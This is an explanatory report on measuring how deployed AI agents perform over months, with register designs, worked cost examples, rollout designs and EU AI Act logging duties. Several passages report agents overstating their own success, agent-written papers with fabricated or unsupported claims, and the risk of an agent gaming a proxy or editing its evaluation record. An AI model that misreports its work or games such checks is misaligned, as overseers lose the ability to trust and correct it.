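That last limit makes the replay possible, because the archive contains the data to answer any question the agent asks about past temperatures. When an agent acts, its log contains only the responses to what it actually did. Suppose a purchasing agent emailed a supplier in March and got a discount. If a newer agent writes a tougher email in the replay, the log has no reply to it. The designers would have to invent one, and the test would then partly measure their guess about the supplier.

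### Reproducing the results

A perfect replay of an agent's analysis would repeat its mistakes, so testing the result requires someone to do the work again. RECLAIM asks agents to do this for papers that people wrote. Salunkhe and colleagues chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, and picked one result from each before any agent started. For a paper on adapting image models, for example, the agent had to run its own experiment and come close to an accuracy of 79.42%.

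The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers released with their code, data and trained model. The best rate was 27% when the trained model was missing and 15% when the code was missing. More computing time would probably not have helped much, because failed attempts used on average only 29% of the time available. The agents' most common mistake, made in 63 of 400 runs, was to rewrite a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

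These rates are probably too low for the best current agents, because the team did not test Claude, GPT or Gemini models and ran each agent only once per paper. Some failures may also be due to problems in the papers. In 76 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but missed the published number, and nobody had reproduced the papers by hand to find out why.

The agents' reports were a poor guide to whether runs had succeeded. They reported success in 128 runs, while the grading model, which examined the logs and output files, confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes but had 10 confirmed, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 and had 27 confirmed. An organisation therefore can't discount every agent's reports by the same amount.

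A single attempt may not settle whether a paper can be reproduced, either. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, ran a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to reproduce papers from the ICML 2026 conference. Its guide for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, required a logbook for every attempt. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that automated judges counted 266 of 2,226 papers as fully reproduced. Independent teams got conflicting results for about 242 others, which nobody would have noticed if only one team had tried each paper.

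There is less evidence about papers that agents wrote themselves. *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) gave six research systems summaries of eight award-winning papers and received 45 manuscripts. Automated reviewers accepted 10, and three human experts then reviewed each of the 10. Of these human reviews, 59% reported fabricated or unsupported claims. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and there were no human papers for comparison. Most of the systems also used older models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, so the 59% is a poor estimate for systems of late 2026.

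Nobody in that study reran the experiments. One of the systems, CycleResearcher, writes papers without running any experiments. Yet reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of their reviews of its work, the lowest share of the four systems that reached human review. The sample was only a few papers, but the result suggests that even experts can't reliably tell from a manuscript whether an experiment took place.

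References are easier to check. Pilditch and colleagues could not confirm 18 of the 46 references in the paper from the 13-million-token run, compared with 4 of 69 in the human paper on the same question. A missing match doesn't prove that an agent invented a reference, but someone has to look for each one.

A few agent-written papers now come with the material for a fuller check. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) released five of them, together with their plans, event records, reviews and code. For outside data, it gives only download instructions and checksums, so the original file may be lost if its owner replaces it.

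## What the cases share, and a record for prospective evaluation

Published plans, logs and checksums let other people check one finished paper. A company that has used an agent for six months has hundreds of finished and unfinished pieces of work, and it needs to know what became of all of them. Studies of agents have each captured part of this:

| Case | Unit followed | Duration | Denominator | Comparison | Main missing record |
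|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzahrani's research agent | One researcher's installation | 115 days | 96 active days | None | Whether anyone accepted the outputs |
| METR's review of SWE-bench patches | Patch | One review each | 475 attempts | 47 human patches | Revisions after the review |
| METR's two trials of AI tools | Task | February to June 2025, then from August 2025 | 246 tasks, then over 800 | Tasks without AI, chosen at random | Tasks that developers withheld |
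| Projects that adopted Cursor | Project | 20 months of data | 806 projects | 1,380 similar projects | How much each developer used Cursor |
| Project Vend | Shop | Several months of 2025 | None for most results | The same shop earlier | Hours of human help |
| Claude Code usage records | Turn or session | Late September 2025 to April 2026 | Turns or sessions | Earlier months | What happened to the work afterward |
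| Waymo's crash data | Fleet of cars | Up to June 2026 | 271.3 million miles | Human drivers in the same counties | Risky situations that ended without a crash |
| OpenAI's incident list | Incident | January to October 2026 | None | None | The runs and actions behind the 19 cases |
| BTS-AgentBench | Replayed episode | Years of sensor data, but no deployment | 267 trials per model | Three models on the same tasks | What a building manager would do with the answers |

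Most of the gaps concern what happened before the agent started, what happened after it finished, or how much people helped. An agent's own software can't fill them unless someone connects it to the organisation's other systems.

Few studies combine a strict comparison with long observation. METR's trials ended when the task was finished, and Alzahrani's 115 days of observation had no comparison. Waymo comes closest to having both, partly because driving a mile is much the same job for a person and a computer, whereas few office tasks are so uniform. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance in 355 papers on building and maintaining agents, with controlled evaluations common and evidence from sustained operation more limited.

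### A register that opens before the work

A prospective evaluation fixes its outcomes, denominators and analysis before anyone collects the data. Its most important record is a register of every task that could have gone to the agent. Such a register would have shown the extent of the selection bias in METR's second trial. Someone enters each task when it arrives, before anyone decides who will do it. If the entries come later, people can forget the tasks that went badly, and the tasks that nobody gave to the agent are not recorded.

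The company also needs a written rule for which tasks are eligible, such as "every request for a new or changed help page, except translations". Without one, a team could decide in June that the tasks the agent failed in March had never been suitable.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, list the counts that a deployment should collect, along with the severity of failures and the amount of human work. A study could define them like this:

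| Count | Possible definition |
|---|---|
| Attempted | The agent started work on the task |
| Declined | The agent, or a rule in its software, refused the task |
| Escalated | The agent handed the task to a person |
| Corrected | A person changed the result before accepting it |
| Reversed | Someone withdrew or undid an accepted result |
| Abandoned | Work stopped without a result or a handover |

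The counts overlap, so they won't add up to the number of tasks. If an editor corrects a page, publishes it and withdraws it a month later, the same task counts as attempted, corrected and reversed. Zhu and Cai also want evaluators to separate technical completion from policy compliance and from outside verification. For example, an agent that publishes an accurate page without the required approval has completed the task but violated policy.

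### Six months of help pages

Suppose a software company uses an agent to write and update its help pages. From January to June, the register collects 1,000 eligible requests:

| Stage | Tasks | What happened to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 1,000 | |
| Attempted | 700 | Writers kept 190, and the agent declined 110 |
| Reported complete | 560 | The agent escalated 90 and abandoned 50 |
| Accepted | 420 | Editors rejected 140 |
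| Still in use after 90 days | 357 | Editors withdrew 24 as wrong and replaced 39 after the product changed |

The company could truthfully report any of these success rates:

accepted / reported complete = 420 / 560 = 75%

accepted / attempted = 420 / 700 = 60%

still in use after 90 days / eligible = 357 / 1,000 = 35.7%

An editor who has just received a page should use the 75%, because it is the chance that a page the agent calls finished is good enough. A writer deciding whether to hand over a request should use the 60%, which includes attempts that produced no page. The 35.7% suits a manager planning next year's staffing, because it is the share of all requests for which the agent produced something lasting. It is a poor measure of the agent's skill, because it includes 190 requests the agent had no chance to try.

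The cost varies even more. The company paid $14,000 for the model, or $25 for each of the 560 reported completions. Its editors also spent an hour on each of those pages, which at $50 an hour comes to $28,000:

($14,000 + $28,000) / 357 = about $118 per lasting page

The model fees come to $25 per reported completion but $39 per lasting page, and the editors' time adds another $78. A full account would also include the time writers spent instructing the agent, the cost of setting it up, and the repair of the 24 pages that were wrong.

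Even then, the company wouldn't know whether the agent had saved money. If pages by human writers cost $150 each on the same basis, they may have cost more than the agent's because the writers kept the hardest requests for themselves.

Counting pages only after 90 days online also lengthens the study. If editors accept 70 pages a month, only about 210 of the 420 accepted over six months will have been online for 90 days by the end of June. Counting the rest as lasting or as failures would overstate or understate the agent's success rate, so the company needs about three months of follow-up after the six months of new requests.

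### Following a request through the company's systems

Each entry in the register needs an identifier that also appears in the agent's trace, the editor's review, the published page and every later edit. If a customer complains that a help page mentions a button that doesn't exist, an investigator can then go from the page to the version that introduced the mistake, and from there to the review, the run and the model. Without the identifier, someone has to match the complaint, the page and the trace by date across three separate systems.

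Such links matter more when several agents contribute to a decision because, as *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out, no single log then contains all of it. The links also have to allow for one request needing three runs, or one run updating four pages. If the register counted every retry as a new task, an agent that needed three attempts at everything would appear to have three times as much work.

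Ge and colleagues report that users of Anthropic's research agent complained that it missed information that was easy to find. The developers couldn't tell whether the agent had searched badly, chosen poor sources or run into a broken tool. They could locate the failures only after they added tracing to the live system.

The whole record for the help pages would look like this:

| Part | What the company stores |
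|---|---|
| Register | Identifier, arrival date, type of request, expected difficulty, who did the work and why |
| Versions | Model, harness, instructions and tools, with the date of every change |
| Runs | Links to traces, start and end times, model fees |
| Human time | Minutes spent on instructions, review, correction and rescue |
| Approvals and corrections | Who decided, when, what they saw, and what they changed |
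| Artifact | Each version of the page, later edits with their reasons, and its status after 90 days |
| Incidents | Kind, severity, how someone found it, and the matching exposure |
| Other costs | Set-up, software, repairs and compensation |

Traces usually cover people less well than they cover tools. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, and proposes logging transfers of authority, oversight checkpoints, repairs and who owned the final decision. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a standard from OWASP, a software security organisation, calls for the approver's identity, the time, the parameters and the outcome of security-critical actions. The parameters matter because an editor who approved an update to the billing page may not have approved the deletion of the old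 one.

A recorded approval shows only that someone clicked a button. Zhu and Cai recommend testing whether people detect planted errors. The help-page company could tell its editors that some drafts will contain deliberate errors, then remove any they miss before the pages are published. Suppose the editors catch 30 of 40 planted errors, or 75%, and all 140 pages they rejected in normal work were faulty. The agent then probably wrote about 187 faulty pages (140 / 0.75), and about 47 got past the editors. That is nearly twice the 24 they later withdrew as wrong. The estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, but they may well be harder.

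The natural exposure for incidents on published pages is the number of pages published. Twenty-four wrong pages out of 420 is a rate of 5.7%. Even if none of them caused a customer to lose data, the 95% upper bound on the rate of data loss is about 0.7% per page.

### Outcomes fixed in advance

Before the first request arrives, the company should define "accepted" and "in use" in writing and choose which measure will be its main result. Otherwise a manager could quote 75% to the board and 35.7% when negotiating a discount with the supplier. "In use" needs particular care because a page that nobody reads can stay online for years. The definition might require that customers opened the page at least ten times in the past month. PARE-M's rule for defining metrics, in Alzahrani's *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (2026), is a good example to follow.

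The plan also has to cover people who drop out. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026) describes a prospective pilot of a clinical agent with 29 physicians and medical students. Of these, 28 made at least one diary entry, but only 16 completed the final evaluation. If 14 of the 16 had praised the agent, approval would have been 88% among those who answered, but anywhere from 48% to 93% among all 29, depending on what the other 13 thought.

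That pilot was prospective, although it lasted only two weeks. A company that finds nine months of traces on its servers has a longer record, but not a prospective study, because the observation wasn't planned. The log contains no requests that went straight to human writers. Software updates may have changed what it records, and the analyst can look at the results before choosing an outcome. Old logs are still useful for finding incidents and for estimating how many tasks a planned study will need.

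### Staggered rollout

A complete register doesn't provide the counterfactual, but a staggered rollout can if chance decides who gets the agent first. Suppose the help-page company had six teams of writers and drew lots for their starting dates:

| Teams | January–February | March–April | May–June |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| 3 and 4 | No agent | Agent | Agent |
| 5 and 6 | No agent | No agent | Agent |

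In March and April, the four teams with the agent spend 20% fewer hours per page than they did the previous autumn. The two teams without it spend 10% fewer, perhaps because the spring requests are simpler. The estimated effect of the agent is 0.80 / 0.90 = 0.89, or 11% fewer hours per page. Comparing only the four teams with the agent before and after would have given 20%.

No team has to give up the agent permanently, which should reduce the kind of refusals METR encountered. A team that knows its starting date might still postpone suitable requests until then. The register would show this because it records when each request arrived and when someone started on it. Many companies already introduce software one team at a time, so drawing lots for the order may add little work.

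The design has weaknesses. There are only 90 ways to assign the six teams to the three dates, so one unusually fast team can strongly affect the result. The comparison of working time ends after four months because all the teams have the agent from May. The company can still follow pages written in March and April for 90 days, but by then teams 5 and 6 may be using the agent to revise their old pages. If the model changes in March, teams 3 and 4 never use the old one, and the company could credit those teams with an improvement that came from the new model.

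### Reviewers and models that change

Scores can also change because the reviewers change. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an agent that conducts job interviews for the recruitment company micro1. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026. One reviewer did all the scoring until late May, when a stricter reviewer joined and scored roughly half of each later batch. Their scores for the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent's estimated improvement of 0.53 over the whole period. The stricter reviewer's arrival hid most of that improvement in the raw scores.

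Some simple numbers show how this happens. Suppose a lenient reviewer gives an average of 80 points, and a strict one gives the same work 70. The agent then improves by 5 points while the strict reviewer takes over half of the work:

apparent change = 5 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0

Zhang and Esposito could correct for this because both reviewers had scored interviews from the same batches. Their correction assumes that neither reviewer got the harder interviews and that neither became stricter over time. A planned study can justify the first assumption by assigning work to reviewers at random. It should also have two independent coders assess a sample of the work without knowing which version of the agent produced it, and measure their agreement with kappa.

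The researchers also checked support tickets, which didn't depend on reviewers. Tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. This is evidence of improvement, but not of its size, because candidates' willingness to complain may have changed while the number of interviews was growing fast.

The interviewing agent's reliability also shifted between the three updates that its developers had logged. Possible causes include settings kept outside the code, a different mix of candidates, and changes by the provider to a model that kept its name. Zhang and Esposito derive how long an evaluation remains useful under such drift:

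weeks = (D² − P) / q

An evaluation is useful for (D² − P) / q weeks, where D is the size of change the company cares about, P is the uncertainty just after the evaluation, and q is the uncertainty that unexplained changes add each week, with P and q both expressed as variances. If D is 0.4, P is 0.04 and q is 0.02, the evaluation is useful for (0.16 − 0.04) / 0.02 = 6 weeks. The estimate for the interviewing agent was about five weeks, but it is imprecise and depends on a few abrupt changes.

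When the company knows the model has changed, it should report results for each version separately. Suppose the help-page agent gets a new model after 350 attempts. Editors accepted 180 pages from the old model's 350 attempts (51%) and 240 from the new model's first 350 (69%). The overall rate of 60% describes neither model. The new model may not have caused the improvement, since the requests or the editors may have changed too.

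Running both versions for a few weeks and randomly assigning requests to them would settle this. Ge and colleagues report that Anthropic kept old and new versions of its research agent running side by side during updates to avoid disrupting agents in the middle of a task. A company that already does this could add random assignment with little extra work.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions

Nobody has to invent a format for the traces. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, publishes shared names for the data that AI systems record. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* covers operations by models and agents, each of which the software stores as a span, a timed record of one operation. With common names, a company can change its monitoring tool without losing the ability to compare March with June.

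The names are not yet stable. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, where they still had "Development" status and no official release by August 21. According to the history compiled by the software company Greptime (2026), one version renamed the field for the model provider, and later versions added evaluation results, tool call details and cached token counts.

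If the field that records the provider were renamed halfway through a study, an analyst who searched only for the old name would find no provider after that point. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* tells existing software to keep using its older version of the conventions by default, so two tools in the same company may use different names for the same field. A planned study should therefore choose one version and convert all other records to it.

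Even a finished standard for spans would cover only the agent's side of the record. The 190 requests that writers kept, an editor's hour of reading, and the removal of a page in August produce no spans.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

European law will require some of these records for AI systems it classes as high-risk. High-risk systems include those for hiring, education and credit, and AI safety components in products such as toys and medical devices. An agent that writes help pages would normally fall outside these categories.

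In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. According to the law firm Cooley, the original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, but the technical standards weren't ready. The European standard for logging, for example, was open for public comment until August 20, 2026, according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026).

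| Duty | Who has it | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Oversight and monitoring (Article 26) | Organisation using the system | Competent people oversee it, and the organisation monitors it and keeps its logs for at least six months |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Provider | A written monitoring plan, with official guidance and a template due by September 2, 2027 |
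| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider | A report within 15 days, within 10 if someone dies, and within 2 in certain grave cases |

*Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives August 2, 2026 as the day the duty to report incidents came into force. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it probably has little effect before then. The European Commission has already published draft guidance and a reporting template.

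A company could meet all these duties and still be unable to evaluate its agent. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists minimum log fields only for certain biometric systems, and those fields don't include declined tasks or hours of human work. The six-month minimum for keeping logs would also be too short for the help-page study, because traces from January would be almost nine months old when the follow-up ended in September.

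*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can satisfy the letter of the logging rule and still fail to support human oversight. For instance, a log with 500 approvals might not include what the approvers could see when they decided, so it may not show that their oversight was effective.

NIST, the US federal standards agency, has concentrated on describing the problem. Its AI centre held three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and reviewed the literature on monitoring. The resulting report by Rao, Keller and colleagues, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, sets out categories of monitoring and the remaining gaps, barriers and open questions.

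### Objections to collecting all this

A record of who reviewed which page, and for how long, could easily be used to rank employees. Editors who expect that may approve pages faster or report fewer hours, which would distort the data and make their jobs worse. The company could replace names with codes, give the key only to the researchers, report hours by team, and promise in writing not to use the records in appraisals.

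The company can't remove the reviewer codes entirely, because it needs to know which scores came from the same person to correct for strict and lenient reviewers. Codes also offer little protection in a team of three, where colleagues can work out who gave a score from the day it was recorded. Employees should therefore have a say in what the company records. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but this gives them less say than asking for their agreement would.

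The same conflict can arise when the law requires logging. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company whose new logs identified the customer organisation but not the individual who had checked a result. The EU AI Act requires the individual's identity for some biometric systems. Recording it would have meant changing how people logged in and could have conflicted with data privacy.

Confidentiality is easier to protect, at least for the main results. The 75%, the 35.7% and the $118 depend only on identifiers, dates, statuses, hours and fees, so the company could share those fields and keep the traces on its own servers. Coders and incident investigators do need the text, but they can work under restricted access. Small counts still need care, because colleagues may be able to guess who was involved if a table shows one serious incident in one team in April.

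People can also manipulate the measures. Suppose that in the next six months, the help-page team gives the agent only the 400 easiest of 1,000 requests. The agent reports 340 complete, editors accept 306, and 270 are still in use after 90 days. The acceptance rate rises from 75% to 90%, while the share of all requests with a lasting result falls from 35.7% to 27%. Publishing both figures makes the manipulation visible.

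Editors can raise the 90-day figure by leaving wrong pages online, so an auditor should check a random sample of surviving pages, and nobody's bonus should depend on the result. The agent could also distort the record, so it shouldn't have permission to edit the register. Zhu and Cai warn that an agent may optimise a proxy for success or change the object under evaluation.

The cost of the extra records depends on how many of them a company already keeps. In *Engaged AI Governance*, setting up a tracing system took about 32 person-hours over two working days, or $1,600 at $50 an hour. Having a second editor spend an hour on each of 56 pages, a tenth of the reported completions, would cost the help-page company another $2,800. The total of $4,400 is about 10% of what the company spent on the model and the editors.

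A small firm could follow a random sample of 100 requests instead of all 1,000. Its estimate of the 35.7% figure would then have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell a useful agent from a useless one. Zhang and Esposito prove in their model that an evaluation has no value if the company can't change anything in response to it, so some firms have no reason to run one.

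The hardest objection to answer is that the company may replace the model before the results arrive. Zhang and Esposito estimate that their evaluations stayed informative for five weeks, and ninety days is already much longer than that. A nine-month study can't help a company choose a model this month, so a benchmark or a short trial is better for that purpose.

The longer study is more useful for decisions that outlast a model, such as how many editors to employ or whether to let the agent publish without approval. It also produces early results, because acceptance can be measured within days. Once the company knows how well acceptance predicts survival for one model, it has a starting point for the next. That relationship may change too, so the company should keep adding to the register and recheck the relationship.

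Finally, someone has to decide who may inspect the data, although the law will give authorities some access. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* explains that providers of high-risk systems must hand over logs they control when an authority makes a reasoned request. The EU's AI Office can copy a company's records, order it to keep data and appoint independent auditors, but only for certain systems, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the national authorities.

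None of these powers would help a researcher who doubts the help-page company's 75%, or a customer who followed a wrong instruction. The company would have to offer access voluntarily, and the offer is more convincing if it comes before anyone knows the results. It could give a university group the coded entries for all 1,000 requests, let an auditor choose which traces to read, and give up any right to block publication except to protect specific secrets. Writers and editors should be able to see the entries about their own work and correct them.
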